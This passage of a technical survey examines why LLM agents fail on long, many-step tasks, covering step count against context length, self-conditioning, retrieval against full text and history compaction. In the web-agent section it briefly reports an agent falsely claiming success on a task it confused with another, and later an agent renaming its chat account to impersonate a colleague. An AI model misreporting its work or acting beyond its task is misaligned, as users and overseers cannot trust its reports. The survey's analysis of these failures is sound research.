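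In that last case, longer prompts cause the failures, but the prompts are long only because the task has many steps. Researchers call the number of dependent steps a task requires its horizon. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that horizon and context length can vary independently. An experiment has to change one while holding the other fixed to show which of them causes failures.

### A web agent returning to an earlier task

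In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that operate a web browser could resume a task after doing other things. They took 56 tasks that an agent had completed in a trial run and split each into two parts. The second part left out something the agent had to recall from the first. For example, the agent might look for hotels near an airport and later for restaurants near "that airport".

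Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history was 25,000 to 150,000 tokens long. They also moved the browser to the page where the last unrelated task had ended. Without the unrelated tasks, success rates were 40 to 50 percent. With 150,000 tokens of history, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4 to 2.7 percent. The paper's summary describes a general drop to below 10 percent, but the rate for o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell only from 46.2 to 21.2 percent.

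The table gives the outcome of each model's attempts in percent, with all history lengths combined.

| Model | Succeeded | Repeated actions until out of steps | Ran out of steps without a loop | Stopped before finishing |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4 | 44.3 | 32.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 40.0 | 11.6 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 2.7 |

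The agents had instructions not to repeat their previous action and on how to get out of a loop, but those that got stuck mostly stayed stuck. Others lost track of the goal, including one that was supposed to find a park map for Six Flags in Mexico but kept looking for restaurants on Yelp, because that was the last unrelated task in its history. In the worst case, an agent reported success because it mistook the last unrelated task for its own. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) also finds that many agents drift from their goals when the surrounding context pushes them toward something else.

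*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, attributes the web agents' failures mainly to loops and lost goals rather than to failed retrieval. The study's own figures don't support such a sharp distinction. Depending on the model, the agent never got back to the right website in 40 to 72 percent of attempts, and in another 21 to 43 percent it found the website but still failed.

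The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the unrelated tasks also added distractors and sent the browser to the wrong website. Success dropped sharply as soon as there were any unrelated tasks, so having to get back to the right website probably caused much of the drop. At 150,000 tokens, three of the models did somewhat better when they first summarized what mattered for the current task.

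### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A web agent can fail because it plans badly or doesn't know how a website works. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed both difficulties by supplying the plan and the knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. Each message then named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

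Each update is scored separately from the ones before, so an old mistake doesn't automatically count as a new one. If the correct total is 40 and the next word is worth −12, the answer should be 28. A model that had wrongly reached 41 still gets credit for answering 29, because it added −12 correctly.

The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and reasoning turned off. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. By the 15th message, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until the 69th message. Accuracy on single updates fell as the conversation went on.

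To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and chose how many were wrong. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at message 100 than at the start, which suggests that length itself has an effect. Accuracy at message 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, although the history's length and format stayed the same. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones.

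DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at message 100 with a correct history, but even these larger models got worse when the history contained mistakes. Turning on reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 could do 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120. But adding up a list is an unusually regular task, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a model would carry out 2,000 varied actions in a software project.

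McMillan's coding agent followed a commenting rule less often as it wrote more functions. Self-conditioning could explain this, since some of the earlier functions broke the rule. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in published notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in 20 percent of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These are judgments from reading the notes, and an agent can repeat a useless action for other reasons, such as seeing no alternative.

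### Mittal's three ways of delivering the same operations

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, concludes that the number of steps drives the decline and context length does not. The study covers nine models, from a Llama model with about a billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and 10,664 runs on four kinds of synthetic task:

- Ledger: keep several account balances up to date and report one.
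- Refchain: follow the value of one variable through a series of assignments, with distractors in between.
- Cipher: apply a series of edits to a short string.
- ToolQA: follow a hidden chain of links with a tool that shows only the next link.

In the first three tasks, Mittal delivered the same set of 2 to 32 operations in three ways. Mittal measured the decline in success using the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate). The slope is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds each time the number of operations doubles, so with a slope of −0.44, each doubling multiplies the odds by e^−0.44, or 0.64. The last column of the table applies each slope to a hypothetical model that succeeds 80 percent of the time with two operations.

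| Delivery | What the model receives | Slope | Odds multiplied by | Success with 32 operations (%) |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Natural | One operation per message, with the full history | −0.44 | 0.64 | 41 |
| Shortened | One operation per message, with a carried-over state and only recent history | −0.69 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Single message | All operations at once | −0.40 | 0.67 | 45 |

The natural delivery did best at every length. The single-message version started lower and declined at about the same rate. Shortening the context made the decline significantly steeper, and Mittal argues that it should have helped if long context were the problem.

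In the shortened version, success fell as operations were added even though the model saw only a limited stretch of history, so agents can fail on tasks with many steps without a long prompt. This doesn't show that long prompts are harmless, because shortening the history also removed the model's working record. In the ledger task, a model with the full history can recalculate a balance that looks wrong, but a model with only a carried-over balance and the last few operations can't correct a mistake in that balance.

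Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, show how much a model can depend on its record. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code. This took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from each round to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 got it exactly right. Another 71 runs produced none, although some of these were aborted development runs. The implied accuracy per call is 99.75 percent counting only the 34 finished runs, and 99.2 percent counting all 105.

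When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, its success rate fell sharply. Restoring the same reasoning as ordinary visible text didn't help, and those runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. The model may depend on its reasoning appearing in the same place as it did during training. These failures happened while the history was still short.

When Sinha and colleagues showed a model only its most recent messages, it kept going for longer, which is the opposite of Mittal's result. In Sinha's task, the model needs only the latest total from its earlier answers, so cutting the history removed old mistakes without removing anything useful. The two results are compatible if the effect of cutting the history depends on what is removed.

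Another gap in Mittal's design is that it never adds irrelevant text while keeping the number of operations fixed. Thirty-two short operations probably fill no more than a few thousand tokens, far below the lengths at which other researchers saw stronger models decline. The comparison of the three deliveries also leaves out ToolQA, the only one of the four tasks in which the model chooses its own actions.

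### A cliff in the tool task

The table shows success rates in percent for five of the nine models on ToolQA, which produced the study's most dramatic results. If accuracy per step is constant, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate. The last column shows the rate this predicts for 16 steps, which is the square of the rate at eight.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Predicted for 16 |
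| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 67 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three strongest models do well up to a point and then fail much faster than pⁿ predicts. Across all tasks, Mittal found that pⁿ fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step wasn't constant even there. In long runs, it averaged 58 percent in the first third and 44 percent in the last. Self-conditioning, longer prompts or harder late steps could each cause that decline. In 21 percent of runs, the model also produced output that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and this became more common with more steps.

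All the rates in the ToolQA table are consistent with 15 trials per cell, so small differences mean little. The models were also old or small by September 2026. Seven of the nine solved the two-step version every time (the text incorrectly gives eight), while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 20 percent and the smallest Llama model scored zero. The collapse within 16 steps applies to these models on this task. It isn't a general limit, since gpt-oss-120b made 196 correct calls.

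### How an average of 0.61 becomes a success rate of 0.42

Mittal uses the results to estimate how well agents would do on well-known tests and in real work. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and a projected success rate of 0.42 for eight-step tasks, but raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives about 0.02. The projections for longer tasks are even further from this formula.

The order of averaging can explain the difference. Raising each combination's reliability to the eighth power and then averaging gives a much higher number than averaging first, because the combinations that almost never fail keep the average up. For example, if 24 percent of combinations have a reliability of 1, 25 percent have 0.95 and 51 percent have 0.26, the average reliability is 0.61, and projections from these values come close to all the published ones.

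| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61ⁿ | Average over the three groups |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.0006 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.00005 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.30 | below 0.000001 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.24 | practically 0 | 0.24 |

The three groups are invented, and other mixtures would fit too. But any mixture has to include combinations of model and task that hardly ever fail, or the average couldn't still be 0.24 after 100 steps. The average has to be taken over these combinations rather than over models alone, because every model did badly on ToolQA. If each model had a single reliability averaged over its four tasks, even one that was perfect on the other three would complete 100 steps less than 20 percent of the time.

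The projections therefore probably come from a real calculation that the paper describes wrongly, but they don't apply to any particular agent. In this mixture, a quarter of the combinations would complete almost any task and half would almost always fail within a few steps. A developer who measured an agent's reliability at 0.61 and expected it to finish 42 percent of eight-step tasks would overestimate its success rate by a factor of about 20.

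### Adding text without adding steps

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested the same task with and without irrelevant text, a comparison missing from Mittal's study, but only on Qwen3-8B with reasoning off. The model received 400 short records, one per message, and for each it wrote down the number of records seen so far, a code, the sum of two numbers and a copied string. Without the irrelevant text, the count was right at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. When a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but the sums were not measurably worse.

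So extra text can cause failure even when the number of steps stays the same. But the software dropped each block from the history after one step, so a typical prompt at step 100 had about 6,700 tokens instead of 5,900. The extra text must have done harm by interrupting the work, since the prompt was hardly longer.

Serval also added 10 to the model's count once, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly from the wrong number, without checking whether that number made sense. In another 20 runs, each message after the change began with a reminder of the correct count, and the model returned to it within two steps every time.

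The closest test for stronger models is *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026). It kept 15 office tasks the same, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website, and increased the amount of material the agent would have to read. Each score in the table is the percentage of 75 runs that succeeded.

| Model | 8,000 tokens of material | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
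| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |

Claude's accuracy fell partly because the software cut the oldest text when the history exceeded the model's 200,000-token window. Gemini 3 Flash lost most of its accuracy even with a window of about a million tokens.

With the same instructions, agents made more tool calls as the material grew to about 96,000 tokens. Beyond that, the number of calls levelled off, although there was still more to read. One agent had to find certain products in a shop with more than 200, but stopped after reading the first 100 and finding none that qualified. Another read a vibration value of 1.61 correctly and later wrote it down as 2.46. The first agent took too few steps, while the second seems to have failed to use text already in its history.

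*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of subtasks instead. The performance of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined gradually and then sharply in all four areas tested, with the earliest decline on the web. Their histories must have grown as well, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of steps, just as *LOCA-bench* doesn't isolate the effect of length. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner method, which changes an environment to lengthen the route to the answer while keeping the information needed the same.

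Agents don't always fail more when they take more steps. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5 percent on hard tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5 percent with 200. It worked about as efficiently in the longer runs, so the 100-step limit had stopped it in the middle of useful work. Some runs still failed for lack of direction. On one trip-planning task, the agent spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and never wrote the required summary.

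None of these studies tests a frontier agent while varying the number of steps and the length of its history independently. The study of logical proofs in Prolog came closest, but it didn't involve agents. On present evidence, Mittal is right that many steps can cause failure without a long prompt, but wrong to rule out the prompt's length and content as causes.

### How a missed rule becomes a later error

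When a run fails, the mistake that caused it often happened much earlier. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs, mostly of systems in which several agents work together. The first fault typically occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run ended, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. A Claude model did the tracing. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often agents correct themselves.

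In one example run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague, then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Nearly all of those turns count as harmless under pⁿ, but the task had already failed when the agent messaged the wrong person.

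In the refund task, a plan that leaves out the approval rule can do the same. The agent writes code and tests that fit the plan, so all the tests pass. Every step after the first mistake can be correct in itself, so more accurate coding wouldn't prevent the failure.

The steps in this task depend on each other, and some matter more than others. An agent that found the rule during planning would only need to add a sentence to the plan, but one that finds it during the review has to change the design, the code and the tests, and by then the history is full of code that lets one person decide on refunds. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recover from an early error, even in fully predictable environments, while agents that compare possible sequences of steps recover more reliably.

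Going back to an earlier point in the run helps only if that point comes before the mistake and the agent then acts differently. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. If the refund agent returns to the start of the implementation, it gets back clean files and the same plan, which still lacks an approval step.

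## Retrieving passages instead of supplying the whole text

Software can store an agent's documents outside its prompt and insert only the passages relevant to the current question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Chroma's test with chat histories showed how much perfectly chosen passages can help, but real software has to find the passages itself.

### From document to prompt

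A typical system works in five steps:

1. **Split.** The software cuts the text into chunks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LaRA*, used chunks of 600 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100 so that a short sentence at a boundary is whole in at least one of them.
2. **Index.** A keyword index records the words in each chunk. A vector index stores an embedding of each chunk.
3. **Search.** The software compares the question with the chunks by shared words, by the similarity of their embeddings, or by both. BM25, a common formula for word matching, gives rare words more weight.
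4. **Rank.** A slower model, the reranker, may read the question together with each of the best candidates and score them again.
5. **Insert.** The highest-scoring chunks, often five, go into the prompt with the question.

In the refund task, the 80,000 tokens from the reading phase would make about 160 such chunks. Five of them total 3,000 tokens, less than 4 percent of the material. A prompt with only these five has far fewer distractors, but the model can't use a passage that the search missed.

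Suppose the search finds the needed passage with probability r, and the model answers correctly with probability a when it has that passage and a few others. If the model can't answer without the passage, retrieval beats the full text when:

r × a > accuracy with the full text

If the search finds the needed passage 90 percent of the time (r = 0.9) and the model then answers correctly 95 percent of the time (a = 0.95), retrieval gets 86 percent of questions right. That would improve the accuracy of a model that gets 75 percent right with the full text, but lower that of a model that gets 90 percent right. If a question needs two passages and the search finds each one independently, accuracy with retrieval drops to 77 percent.

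### Full text against five passages in 2024

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, compared retrieving passages with supplying the whole text on nine sets of questions about long English texts. The retrieval system supplied five 300-word chunks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Full text | Five chunks | Router | Router's tokens, compared with full text |
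| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.7 | 37.3 | 46.4 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 32.6 | 48.9 | 61% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 32.1 | 30.3 | 35.3 | 39% |

On average, all three models scored higher with the full text than with retrieval. The paper's text gives different margins (7.6, 13.1 and 3.6 points) because they cover only the seven datasets with shorter texts. On the two with longer texts, the advantage of full text grew to 29 points for Gemini, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with retrieval, probably because its 16,000-token window couldn't hold the whole text.

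Supplying more chunks raised the retrieval scores, and beyond 50 chunks the methods scored about the same. But 50 chunks hold 15,000 words, about twice the average length of the shorter texts, so at that point the system was often supplying nearly the whole text.

Self-Route, the router in the table, first gives the model the five chunks, and the model either answers or declares the question unanswerable. It receives the full text only if it declares the question unanswerable. This works because the two methods usually agree. They produced identical answers, including wrong ones, for 63 percent of the questions. However, a model given a misleading passage may answer confidently and so never receive the full text.

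### When more passages lower accuracy

Adding passages doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) searched Wikipedia for answers to questions people had typed into Google, and varied the number of passages in the prompt. With e5, a strong vector search, the accuracy of all four models rose and then fell or levelled off, while with BM25 it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

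The stronger search method, e5, found a relevant passage for 90 percent of the questions when it retrieved 40 passages, compared with 73 percent for BM25. But its wrong passages were also closer to the question. To isolate their effect, Jin and colleagues gave models one correct passage and a growing number of wrong ones. Wrong passages from e5 did more harm than those from BM25 or a random selection. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with ones that resembled an answer.

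The best number of passages also depends on the model. In *LaRA*, Qwen-2.5-72B kept improving as it received more passages, while the 7-billion-parameter version did best with a moderate number. A developer who switches to a stronger model should therefore test the number again.

### LaRA's four kinds of question

*LaRA* tested 11 models on 2,326 questions about novels, research papers and financial reports. The texts came close to filling context windows of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. To answer, a model had to locate a fact, reason from the text, compare two parts of it, or recognise that the text didn't contain the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the longer texts.

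| Question type | GPT-4o, full text | GPT-4o, retrieval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieval | Qwen-2.5-7B, full text | Qwen-2.5-7B, retrieval |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Locate | 87.7 | 82.2 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 68.9 | 74.1 |
| Reason | 79.4 | 70.3 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 44.7 | 50.9 |
| Compare | 64.7 | 40.8 | 58.4 | 33.2 | 39.5 | 29.2 |
| Recognise a missing answer | 56.3 | 67.3 | 77.6 | 84.7 | 42.5 | 71.0 |
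| All | 72.0 | 65.2 | 73.8 | 65.9 | 48.9 | 56.3 |

Across all 11 models, supplying the full text scored an average of 2.4 points higher than retrieval at 32,000 tokens, but retrieval scored 3.7 points higher at 128,000. Almost all of retrieval's lead at 128,000 tokens comes from one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored 15.2 percent with the full text and 53.3 percent with retrieval. Without that model, the average lead shrinks to 0.2 points. The evidence for the split between strong and weak models is therefore stronger than the evidence that retrieval is generally better on long texts.

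Comparison questions were the hardest for retrieval. Li and colleagues found that some of these questions described one side of the comparison in detail and barely mentioned the other, so the search returned only half of what the model needed. Others were too abstract to resemble any passage.

Retrieval's advantage on unanswerable questions is less impressive than it looks, because a model that sees five passages without the answer will tend to reply that the text doesn't mention it. That reply is right when the fact is absent from the full text, but the model may also give it when the fact is there and the search missed it.

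### Choosing the method before searching

Self-Route always searches first. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pre-Route, in which a model chooses between retrieval and the full text before any search, based on the question and a few details about the document, such as its type, length and opening lines. The table compares the methods, with the share of questions sent to the full text in brackets. LaRA scores here are grades from 0 to 4, and LongBench v2 scores are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

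| Test and answering model | Full text | Retrieval | Self-Route | Pre-Route |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| LaRA, Qwen3-235B | 3.51 | 3.33 | 3.34 (34%) | 3.43 (27%) |
| LaRA, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.44 | 3.38 | 3.36 (31%) | 3.47 (27%) |
| LaRA, Qwen3-1.7B | 2.13 | 2.70 | 2.22 (34%) | 2.71 (5%) |
| LongBench v2, Qwen3-235B | 52 | 45 | 50 (47%) | 50 (38%) |
| LongBench v2, DeepSeek-R1 | 53 | 49 | 54 (35%) | 55 (40%) |

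Pre-Route's clearest success is with the smallest model, which did much worse with the full text. Pre-Route supplied the full text for only 5 percent of the questions, while Self-Route kept falling back on it. With the large models, the two routers perform similarly. Pre-Route costs less than always supplying the full text, but Qwen3-235B still scored highest with the full text on both tests, although the paper's summary presents Pre-Route as the better option.

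The average cost of a question under a router is:

C = C_route + p × C_full + (1 − p) × C_retrieval

Chen and colleagues put the cost of reading 100,000 tokens at 2.8 cents, a retrieval call at 0.08 cents and a Pre-Route decision by the large model at 0.11 cents. Given the share of LaRA questions that each router sends to the full text with Qwen3-235B, Pre-Route costs about 0.9 cents per question and Self-Route about 1.0. Most of the saving comes from using either router rather than from the choice between them, and reading the full text accounts for almost all of the remaining cost.

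### Best passages first and last

If models use the start and end of a prompt best, the most relevant passages should go there. Jin and colleagues proposed putting the most relevant passage first, the next most relevant at the end, and so on, alternating inward, so that five ranked passages appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. They tested this on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and found that it made almost no difference with a few passages but consistently improved accuracy with many.

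Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found a reason why the rule might fail in practice. They measured how misleading a wrong passage is by telling a model to give no answer unless the passage contains one:

distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model gives no answer

A passage above 0.8 counted as a hard distractor. The better search methods returned at least one in the top ten passages for more than 60 percent of questions. Hard distractors misled Qwen 2.5 7B more often near either end of the prompt, where the model also made best use of correct passages. They misled it in 36 to 44 percent of cases there, compared with 28 to 34 percent in the middle. Moving the highest-ranked passages to the ends therefore also moves some of the worst distractors there.

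The team then tested five orderings of the top five passages on 1,500 questions. The last two columns show orderings based on the position effects the team had measured for each model. One puts the highest-ranked passages where the model best uses a correct passage, and the other puts them where a distractor does the least harm.

| Model | Best first | Best last | Random order | Best in favoured places | Best where distractors do least harm |
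| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No ordering differed significantly from a random one. Qwen's favoured positions were last and then first, which almost exactly matches the common advice, and the gain over random order was 0.7 points.

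The cancelling effect of the distractors may not be the whole explanation, because such short prompts had little position effect to exploit. With one correct passage among four harmless ones, Qwen's accuracy varied only from 79.0 to 82.7 percent with the correct passage's position. This is also consistent with the gains that Jin and colleagues found with many passages, where the middle is longer.

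The best position for a document also differs between models. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (Hutter, Rau and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with one correct document placed among similar ones. Llama 2 did worse when the correct document came last, while Mixtral did worse when it came first. On one set of questions, Llama 2 did best with the correct document in the middle.

A simpler option is to keep the passages in their source order, which preserves the sequence of events or arguments. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu tested this against two more elaborate systems in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*. According to Banerjee and colleagues' summary, simple retrieval can match such systems when both get the same number of tokens. So the order is hardly worth a developer's time with five or ten passages, but it's worth testing on the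 model being used when there are dozens. Even then, supplying fewer passages may work better.

### Agents that search repeatedly

The systems described so far search once, using the question as written. This fails when the right search depends on an earlier result. For example, to find the nationality of a song's performer, a system must first find out who the performer is. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* identifies such questions as a main cause of retrieval failures, along with questions that are too general or too complex, and questions whose answers the text only implies.

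An agent can search, read the result and search again. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) describes an agent that lists the documents in a folder, searches them for keywords, reads more text around each match, and tries other words if it finds nothing. It doesn't need a prebuilt index, whereas most conventional systems search one, as *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) points out.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with newer models. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven long-text tests, either giving the model the entire text or letting it read parts of the text from files with ordinary command-line tools. Across all tests and settings, reading selectively changed Opus 4.5's accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by +1.0 to +30.9 points. For most questions, the model reading selectively read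 roughly the same amount however long the document was.

This reverses the 2024 result, but the largest gains need careful interpretation. Some of the texts had 500,000 tokens or more, too many to fit in Opus 4.5's window of 200,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are the fairer comparison because its window is 1.05 million. The tools may also do more than search, since one of the tests asks for the most frequent words in a text, which a short program can count exactly. Still, the seven tests include LOONG, whose questions draw on several complete reports or legal cases, and no setting on any test lowered either model's score by more than 0.4 points. So repeated reading seems to work much better than a single search when the evidence is scattered.

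Belcak and colleagues estimate that selective reading was 6.5 to 54.6 times cheaper for Opus 4.5 and 4.4 to 233.3 times cheaper for GPT-5.6 Sol. These estimates include a discount for short prompts, because providers can generate text more cheaply from them. Customers who pay the same price per token at any length don't get that discount, so they would save less.

The effect of the type of search is less clear. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 116 questions about long chat histories using either grep, a program that finds exact strings of text, or vector search. In their main result, grep was more accurate with all ten combinations of model and agent software when search results went straight into the prompt. But when they repeated the test on the full histories in a second experiment, apparently under the same conditions, the scores differed.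 The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and agent software | Grep, first experiment | Vector, first | Grep, second experiment | Vector, second |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1 | 83.6 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7 | 75.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 89.7 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chronos | 91.4 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 84.5 |
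| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 89.7 |

The winner changes in three of these five rows, and Claude Code's score with grep rises by 17 points. The paper doesn't explain these changes. The Chronos agents also began every question with 15 passages from a vector search, even when they could use only grep afterwards. These results don't establish that either kind of search is better.

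How an agent receives search results can matter more. When the software wrote them to a file that the agent then had to open, GPT-5.4's accuracy with grep in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1 to 55.2 percent, even though the search was the same.

Grep finds a passage only if the agent guesses words that are in it. An agent that searches for "process_return" would miss a rule about refunds, though it could try "refund" next. Vector search can find a paraphrase, but it also returns passages that are merely on the same subject.

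### A rule that nobody searches for

Trying again helps only an agent that knows something is missing. Like MRCR and GraphWalks, the tests of retrieval tell the model what to look for, but in a task with several phases the agent has to come up with the question itself. If s is the probability that it searches for a rule at all and r the probability that it then finds it, the probability that the rule reaches the prompt is:

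s × r

Better indexes, rerankers and repeated searches raise r. But if the agent searches for approval rules in only half of its runs, the rule will be missing from the other half, however good the search is.

In the refund task, a search for "refund requirements" would probably find the approval rule, because the rule mentions refunds. Suppose instead that the rule is in a finance policy and says that two people must authorise any outgoing payment above 500 euros. During the implementation, the agent will search for practical details, such as how the shop's software sends money to a card. The policy doesn't cover these, so the searches may miss it. The comparison questions in LaRA pose a similar problem, because they barely mention one of the two passages the model needs.

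Supplying the full text helps here because the policy is already in the prompt, where attention compares it with whatever the agent is writing, even if the agent never runs a search. The model may still fail to connect the two.

Belcak and colleagues argue that an agent can keep its whole history in a file and consult it on a "need-to-know basis". In their example, an agent records coin tosses and later has to report one of them. It can look up the right toss because the task names it. An agent that starts to write refund code has no such cue to look up the payment policy, because the task doesn't mention it.

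A developer can automate part of the search, for example by having the software look for rules about payments, permissions and personal data at the start of every phase. This raises s for those subjects but not for others. Rules that apply to the whole task are usually short, so it is safer to keep them in every prompt and use retrieval for the long reference material, where the agent can work out what to look up from a coding error or a failed test.

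## Summarising or deleting an agent's history

Retrieval limits what enters an agent's prompt from outside, but the history of the agent's own steps still builds up there. Most of this history is tool results, such as the contents of files and the output of test programs. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool results made up about 84 percent of the tokens in an average step of a coding agent.

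Developers shorten the history in two main ways. Observation masking deletes old tool results but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions. Compaction replaces whole steps with a model-written summary.

### One short history, shortened both ways

Suppose the refund agent has taken six steps and is about to take a seventh. Both methods leave the last two steps unchanged.

With masking, the software replaces each older tool result with a short placeholder, for example a note that it has left out 300 lines. Each placeholder takes up about 20 tokens here.

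Compaction takes more work:

1. The software waits until six full steps have accumulated.
2. It sends the oldest four to a model and asks for a summary, which here has 500 tokens.
3. It builds a new prompt from the original task, the summary and the last two steps.
4. After four more steps it does the same again, and the new summary also covers the old one.

The table gives token counts. Where there are two numbers, the first is for reasoning and action and the second is for the tool result.

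| Part of the history | Full | After masking | After compaction |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Instructions and task | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1. Read the design document | 300 + 5,000 | 300 + 20 | in the summary |
| 2. Read the refund code | 300 + 3,000 | 300 + 20 | in the summary |
| 3. Edit the refund code | 800 + 100 | 800 + 20 | in the summary |
| 4. Run the tests | 200 + 3,500 | 200 + 20 | in the summary |
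| Summary of steps 1 to 4 | – | – | 500 |
| 5. Edit the refund code again | 600 + 100 | 600 + 100 | 600 + 100 |
| 6. Run the tests again | 200 + 900 | 200 + 900 | 200 + 900 |
| Total | 16,000 | 4,480 | 3,300 |

Compaction gives the shorter prompt, but the summarising model first has to read 13,200 tokens. Masking needs no extra model call, but the history keeps growing because all the reasoning stays. After 100 steps of the same average size, the masked history would have about 47,000 tokens and the full history 251,000. With compaction, the prompt never holds more than the task, one summary and six full steps.

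After masking, the design document's rule about approvals is still in the prompt only if the agent wrote it down in its reasoning at step 1. But the agent can still see that it read a design document, and can open it again. After compaction, the rule is there only if the summary includes it, and the summary may not mention the document at all.

### Masking against summaries on 500 software tasks

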